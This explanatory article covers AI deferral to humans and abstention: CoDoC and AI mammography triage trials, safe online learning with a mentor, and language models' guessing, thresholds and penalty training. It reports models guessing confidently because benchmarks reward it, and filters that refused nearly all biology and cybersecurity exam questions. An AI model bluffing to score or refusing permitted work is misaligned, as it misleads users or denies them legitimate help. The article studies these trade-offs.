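
### Dividing mammograms between AI and clinicians

Hospitals often can't retrain a diagnostic AI, because regulators approved it in its present form or because another company owns it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, an add-on designed for this situation. CoDoC learns from past cases, each of which must include the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right at each score. It typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high,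 and sends the cases in between to a clinician. A single setting determines how much a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer. In Britain, two specialists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
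| Two readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

In both CoDoC rows, the cases CoDoC handed over went to the usual two readers. The headline result was 25% fewer false positives than two readers, with the same rate of missed cancers and about a third of the readings (0.7 per woman instead of 2.1). The rounded figures in the table give a reduction in false positives closer to 21%.

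Per 10,000 women, the last CoDoC setting finds about four more cancers than the one above it and raises about 177 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a cancer is more than about 41 times as bad as a false alarm.

CoDoC didn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false alarms for three of them. The other two were so much better than the radiologists that handing cases over brought no significant gain, and there was almost nothing to gain even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test data. A person who is worse than the system overall can still be useful, but only if the system's score can be used to identify the cases the person would do better on.

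All of this work used old records. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes it as theoretical and notes that none of it took place in a real clinic. The clinicians had read the mammograms during ordinary screening, without an AI that had already removed the easy ones.

Trials with real patients have since tested simpler rules, in which the AI's estimate of risk determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and also helped them spot possible cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to this method or to ordinary double reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without,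 and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The most important measure was the rate of cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AI was therefore no worse by the trial's standard, though the difference could be due to chance. Because the AI also helped with detection, the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

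*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which AI alone cleared low-risk mammograms, and compares this with double reading of the same women's images. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But 14.8% more women were called back for further tests, an increase too large to meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than double reading.

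The results differ partly because the designers chose different thresholds. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, finds that the number of women called back fell by 20% in a Danish programme and was roughly unchanged in MASAI. It attributes such differences to the threshold and to how each programme settles disagreements, and treats the saving in workload, 44.2% in MASAI, as the operator's choice. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, finds that triage reduced callbacks by 11% and kept cancer detection at about the same level, partly because the studies had set their thresholds to preserve detection.

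A British study modelled two thresholds on the same programme. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one would have saved 44% of the workload and missed one cancer that ordinary double reading found, while the other would have saved 37% and missed none. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a Norwegian study of past cases in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women, that saves roughly 8,600 readings for each cancer missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time.

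### Asking while still learning

CoDoC learns from a fixed set of past cases. A system can also start with little knowledge and ask questions as it goes. Its designer then wants guarantees that it will make few serious errors and ask fewer questions over time.

Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a strict version in 2008, called "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", in which case it is then given the correct answer. The probability that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must be low, and it may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

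Suppose the photo app has 1,000 candidate rules for telling cats from dogs, and one of them is always right. The app answers only when all the remaining rules agree. Otherwise it asks a person and discards every rule that disagrees with the reply. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the app asks at most 999 questions and never makes an error.

An app that guesses what most of the remaining rules predict, and then learns the correct answer, makes at most nine errors, because each error eliminates at least half of those rules. If the penalty is 0.2 for a question and 10 for an error, the worst-case total is about 200 for the cautious app and 90 for the one that guesses. The cautious app has the lower worst case only if the penalty for an error is more than about 22. Its guarantee also fails if the person gives one wrong reply, because the app then discards the correct rule.

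Learning by guessing is unacceptable when an error can't be undone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe through all T steps, and its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's replies. This fits the flea treatment example, since an owner whose cat dies may never report it to the app.

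Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step minus the agent's chance. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks on a share of steps approaching zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

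The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a wrong action might carry a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that guesses is wrong half the time, and over a million steps its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

The positive result needs two further assumptions:

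- **Similar cases call for similar actions.** If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- **The mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.** It follows a fixed rule from a family that the agent knows, and the family can't fit arbitrary patterns without limit. For some families, the inputs must also be somewhat spread out, so that an opponent can't choose each one exactly.

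The agent keeps a weight for each rule in an approximate version of the family. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the input, and lowers the weights of the rules that disagree with the reply.
2. Otherwise, it picks a rule at random according to the weights and looks up the action that the rule recommends.
3. If the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it too. If not, it asks.

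The random questions keep the number of mistakes low. The similarity check limits the harm from each one, because the agent only takes actions that the mentor has taken in a similar situation. The agent needs no information about how bad a catastrophe would be or where the risks lie.

The guarantee is slow to take effect, though. If n numbers describe each situation, then apart from constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) over T steps, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million steps, these expressions equal 0.01 and 10% for n = 1, and 0.52 and 72% for n = 10. To halve the share of questions, the agent needs 64 times as many steps when n = 1, and over 4 trillion times as many when n = 10. Image classifiers usually describe a photograph with hundreds of numbers. The result is therefore valuable mainly as a proof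 that safe learning is possible with ever less supervision, and it doesn't give a practical estimate of how much supervision a real system needs.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance, so if the mentor gives dog products to 2% of cats, the agent may learn to do the same. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent in applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

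### Busy reviewers

A mentor who answers every question has to have the time. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. A fixed price of 0.2 is then misleading, because a question also takes the reviewer away from other questions. If the app has more questions than the reviewer can answer, it should raise the price until the numbers match. The last column shows the highest price at which each photograph is still worth a question:

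| Photograph | Cheapest action without asking | Cost of the person's errors | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, 20% cat | abstain, 0.3 | 0.056 | 0.244 |
| Animal, 60% cat | abstain, 0.3 | 0.128 | 0.172 |
| Fruit, 20% orange | "apple", 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Fruit, 50% orange | abstain, 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The app should ask first about the fruit that is equally likely to be an apple or an orange, even though confusing cats and dogs can cost ten times as much. The app can already avoid that costlier mistake by abstaining, so a question can never save more than 0.3. If the app weren't allowed to abstain, it should ask about the blurred animal first, because that question would be worth up to 0.744, compared with up to 0.48 for the fruit.

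Frequent questions also annoy people. Aycı and colleagues want their privacy assistant to ask its user only when necessary, because an assistant that asks about every photograph saves its user no work.

### What the reviewer sees

The calculations so far assume that the person makes the same mistakes whatever the system shows them. Suppose the app displays its own guess, "dog", next to the question, and the person starts to rely on it. The person now misses 10% of cats instead of 2%, and errs on only 1% of dogs. The cost of asking about the blurred animal rises from 0.256 to

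$$0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.408$$

The person's overall error rate has risen only from 2% to 2.8%, but the app would now do better to abstain. Hiding the guess avoids this problem but also withholds information that a careful reviewer could use.

Dvijotham and Cemgil write that before using a system like CoDoC, hospitals still have to understand, among other things, how clinicians interact with AI. A large British trial may provide some evidence. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that recruitment began on 23 November 2026 and that the trial has two versions. In one, the AI grades each mammogram before the specialists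 see it. In the other, the AI examines the images only after the specialists have assessed them, so it can't affect their first impression.

### When silence is dangerous

Plaut and colleagues' agent can't abstain. It has to act or ask at every step, as a car on a road does, because doing nothing is also an action with consequences. Abstaining may also do harm in the photo app. In the earlier example where some owners who get no label buy the dog product anyway, abstaining on the blurred animal costs 0.84, slightly more than answering "cat". Asking still costs 0.256, so a question is worth far more than it was when abstaining cost less.

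But a question helps only if someone replies in time. If abstaining costs 0.3 in every case and one question in five gets no reply, the app's average cost when it asks is 0.2 for the question, 0.045 for the person's mistakes and 0.06 for abstaining when nobody replies. That adds up to 0.305, slightly more than the cost of abstaining without asking. In a car, the delay can be the main drawback of asking. At 108 km/h, the car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a driver takes to look up and understand the situation.

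A person may not reply, so a system that asks needs a default action, which the designer can choose by expected cost like any other action. If owners who get no label may buy the dog product, the app should default to "cat" for the blurred animal, since its expected cost of 0.8 is lower than 0.84. A car could default to braking, which is fairly safe on an empty street but can cause a collision on a busy motorway.

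## Do language models take the cost of errors into account?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text instead of choosing from four labels, but when asked a factual question, it has much the same options as the photo app. It can give its best guess, say that it doesn't know, or ask for more information. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucinations, which are confident, plausible falsehoods, persist partly because developers compare models using tests that reward guessing.

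Part of the problem arises earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to abstain on those birthdays, but developers have little reason to train it that way if abstaining lowers its test scores.

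### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday that the model doesn't know, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point. Of ten influential benchmarks it examined, only one gave even slight credit for admitting uncertainty.

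Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still scores 0. Answering earns

$$p - (1-p)L$$

on average, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With L = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. This is Chow's rule with points in place of costs, since a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less than a right one and abstaining scores 1 point less. A test can create the same threshold without penalizing wrong answers by giving L/(1 + L) points for abstaining.

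Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 0.08 points. OpenAI had published figures from a different run in 2025 that showed the same pattern. In that run, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while the newer model was right on 22% and wrong on 26%.

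The difference in accuracy came from guessing. When both models were instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, and o4-mini's was 20.2%. But GPT-5-mini's error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It gained about one right answer for every ten additional wrong ones, so abstaining had been the better choice unless errors cost almost nothing.

### Stating the penalty in the question

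The right threshold for answering depends on how a test scores errors, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in each question. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, using error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Their prompts expressed each penalty as the equivalent reward for abstaining.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. When L = 0, it picks the better of the two instead. The table shows average scores per question. The two accuracy columns come from prompts that didn't mention scoring.

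| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated | L = 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who advertises accuracy has a reason to leave the check out. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the check raised the score at every penalty, including zero.

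Telling the models about the penalty helped all four at L = 1, and with one exception they abstained more as the penalty rose. But they didn't abstain enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. A model with accurate probabilities that answered only above the threshold would get more than 75% right. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or failed to apply the threshold.

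Open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer, also don't measure whether a model can judge the cost of an error from context. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A good assistant therefore has to work out for itself that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film date.

### When one wrong answer is worse than another

These tests apply the same penalty to every wrong answer to a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary more than this. They note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's capacity limit, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. However, they deliberately simplified their scoring to three outcomes (right, wrong and no answer).

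Suppose someone asks an assistant how much a goods lift can carry, and the assistant assigns probabilities of 30% to 800 kg, 60% to 1,000 kg and 10% to 1,200 kg. Overstating the capacity costs 100 because people may overload the lift. Understating it costs 1 because they may make an extra trip, and abstaining costs 5.

| Answer | Expected cost | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 30% |
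| 1,000 kg | 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 30.1 | 60% |
| 1,200 kg | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 10% |
| No answer | 5 | |

The answer with the lowest expected cost is "800 kg", which has a 70% chance of being false. No single penalty for wrong answers would lead the assistant to give it. If the penalty L is below 1.5, the best policy is to answer "1,000 kg", and if L is above 1.5, it is to abstain. Raising the penalty can therefore reduce the expected cost from 30.1 to 5, but never to 0.7, the expected cost of answering "800 kg". A rubric could state separate penalties for overstating and understating, but the experiments described below all use one penalty for every wrong answer.

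Training the assistant to state that the capacity is 800 kg would still be a mistake. The photo app's "cat" was a decision about flea treatment, and users could misread it as the app's belief. The problem is worse in a chatbot, because "The capacity is 800 kg" is plainly a statement of fact. The owner might repeat it to someone for whom an error would have different consequences, such as an engineer deciding whether the lift needs replacing.

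The assistant can avoid this by separating its belief from its recommendation: "The capacity is probably 1,000 kg, but it could be 800, so don't load more than 800 kg until you've checked." The quality of the stated belief depends only on the probabilities, while the recommendation also depends on the costs. The engineer can use the belief and ignore the recommendation. A grader looking for one correct number has no good way to score such a reply. Kalai and colleagues would like tests to handle hedged answers, such as those beginning "I would guess".

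### Do stated stakes change what models do?

Other researchers have found models less responsive to stated penalties than Kalai and colleagues did. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and were wrong on more than 10%.

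Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, looked for the step at which models go wrong when deciding whether to answer. They used multiple-choice questions and older models such as GPT-4o. In one condition, a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On hard science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could calculate expected value, but mostly failed to use it while also answering a question.

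Using a separate prompt for each step of the decision helped. The model first answered the question, then estimated its confidence, and finally decided whether to submit the answer. When a wrong answer lost 8 points and a right one earned 1, this raised GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt brought no consistent gain. However, separate prompts made the models too cautious when the penalty for errors was small. With 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the six models' average normalised score on the science questions fell from 0.34 to 0.30.

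A simpler remedy is to let a fixed rule, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), models stated their confidence and chose whether to answer, but their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer, L, varied from 0.1 to 100. When the researchers instead applied the threshold L/(1 + L) to each model's stated confidence, scores improved for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

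Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty and didn't act on it, but the models' stated confidence was also inaccurate. On this exam, it differed from actual accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average, and all ten models scored below zero even with the external threshold. They would have needed much better probabilities as well as a better decision rule to beat a policy of always abstaining.

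In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested the open-rubric proposal itself and tried to separate these causes. The main experiments used 12 versions of four small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Under the original wording with a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less often.

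The models therefore responded to the suggestion that they could abstain, and hardly at all to the number. For one version, the model also abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 40% of questions, which is inconsistent if its belief about the answer stays the same.

Moon then showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to submit it, so the models didn't have to judge their own confidence. An answer with a 70% chance of being right should pass a threshold of 50% and fail one of 90%. On a scale where 1 means following this rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when there was no question to answer, which fits the earlier result with gambles. Accurate probabilities alone would therefore not have been enough to make these models follow the rule.

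Kalai and colleagues' four models abstained more as the penalty rose, and Moon's models were far smaller, so the findings above do not show that the largest models ignore thresholds. Differences in wording may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *I-CALM* (2026) also tries to influence models through the prompt alone, combining stated payoffs with instructions to be humble and truthful. According to Moon, it found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, even though either can produce the same threshold. A high abstention rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model takes the cost of errors into account.

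### Training with penalties

If stating the penalty isn't enough, developers can put it into training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the rewards they earn. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost L. They trained a separate model for each penalty. The table gives their results on hard school-competition maths, with the score per 100 problems at three penalties worked out from them:

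| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these three models has the highest score at its own penalty. The penalty of 1 seems worthwhile, because it removed almost half of the errors and lost only one right answer per 100 problems. High penalties can make a model abstain too often. On a set of logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain on everything.

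Mohamadi and colleagues also passed each problem from the most cautious model to less cautious ones until one answered. This restored accuracy to 90.0%, but errors rose to 10.0%, close to the 11.4% of the model trained without a penalty. The last model in the chain answers more readily than the first, but it isn't necessarily better at solving the problems.

A developer would prefer one model that can follow whatever penalty the user states. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used a threshold that changed at random from question to question, and their model abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold was.

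They did better by training the model to state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards. One version of their reward is the penalised score averaged over all possible thresholds. If the model states confidence c, this reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model whose true chance of being right is q then earns

$$2cq - c^2 = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

on average. This is highest when c = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance. It is the language-model version of leaving the costs until later.

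He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a reason why the direct approach had failed. The usual training method, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight replies are wrong and four are "I don't know":

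| | Reward for wrong | Reward for "I don't know" | After subtracting the average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 and +0.5 | −1 and +1 |
| L = 9 | −9 | 0 | −4.5 and +4.5 | −1 and +1 |

The division removes the difference between the two penalties except in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. Such groups were rare, so He and colleagues dropped the division. Questions with large penalties could then have dominated training, so the team gradually scaled down all the rewards for questions with high thresholds. This left the best action for each question unchanged.

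The result was a single model that responds to the target stated in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition maths, it responded to changes of one percentage point in the target, including at some targets stricter than any in training.

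An accuracy of 81% is below the 90% that the prompt asked for. The shortfall was largest on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, where the model knew about 5% of the answers, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell short of the targets by an average of 38 points. A larger model almost met its targets when He and colleagues pooled all the test questions, but its shortfall on SimpleQA was nearly the same. A user who relies on a target of 90% could therefore be badly misled on the kind of question that most often produces hallucinations.

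Training can also teach a model to respond to the wrong part of the prompt. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, though it should answer more when the threshold is lower. At a threshold of 75% it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 93%. After training on four thresholds, the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should, but the added sentence still affected how often it answered.

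Applying a threshold outside the model avoids such surprises, since a stricter threshold can never lead to more answers. But it has the same weakness as any rule based on estimated probabilities. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied a 75% threshold to a set about more obscure subjects, the result was worse than always abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also compares the two approaches, and its clearest result favours a separate selector that decides whether to show a fixed model's answer. On trivia questions, the selector let through more answers than a simpler confidence filter, with a lower error rate.

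### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it sets L = 1. At the launch in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

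The highest score doesn't belong to the most accurate model. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of questions, so its score of 46 means that it was wrong on about 22%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. Together with its score, this implies the following figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 9 |
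|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | about 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about −130 |

With these answers, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for an error is less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better otherwise. The last column assumes that neither model would change its answers if the prompt stated the penalty of 9. Claude Fable 5.1 might abstain more in that case, and a benchmark with one fixed penalty can't measure whether it would.

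The hallucination rate is a poor measure on its own, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. On the main score, a model at least misses out on points for the right answers it fails to give.

### Misuse filters

A model may also withhold an answer because the answer could help someone do harm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has filters for requests that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example. Such a filter can err by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one. The first error is much worse, but the second is much more common if nearly all requests are harmless.

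Instead of simply refusing, Anthropic can send a flagged request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some invented numbers show why this can be a good idea. Suppose that helping with misuse costs 10,000 if the strong model does it and 100 if the weak one does, because the weak one is less useful to an attacker. For a harmless request, a refusal costs 1 and an answer from the weak model costs 0.1. The cheapest action depends on the probability of misuse:

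| Probability of misuse | If the filter can only refuse | If it can use the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.001% | strong model answers | strong model answers |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | strong model answers | weaker model answers |
| 0.01% to 0.9% | refuse | weaker model answers |
| above 0.9% | refuse | refuse |

The weaker model handles most requests that would otherwise be refused, but also some that the strong model would have answered. A low-cost alternative to refusing therefore justifies a more sensitive filter, just as the photo app abstains more often when abstaining has a lower cost.

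Claude Fable 5's filters were sensitive. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model fell back on Claude Opus 4.8 for about 8% of the tasks in one broad set of tests. The testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. According to the same article, the model scored 93.2% on a graduate-level science exam, the second-best result, when the weaker model's answers were included. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.6% and fell to 94th place. The filters must have flagged more than a third of the questions, although they were only exam questions. The gap between the scores also shows how much the fallback reduces the cost of a false alarm.

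These benchmarks measure only false alarms. Removing the filters would improve scores on benchmarks that count refusals as failures, so the scores don't show whether Anthropic set the threshold in the right place. That depends on how often the filters miss real misuse and how much harm the missed misuse would do, which are much harder to measure.

The threshold should also depend on how much harm misuse of the strong model could do. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that questions about biology and chemistry don't trigger the fallback in Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers that model less dangerous in those fields. In the example above, if misuse of the strong model cost 1,000 instead of 10,000, the filter should switch to the weaker model at a probability of about 0.011% instead of 0.001%.
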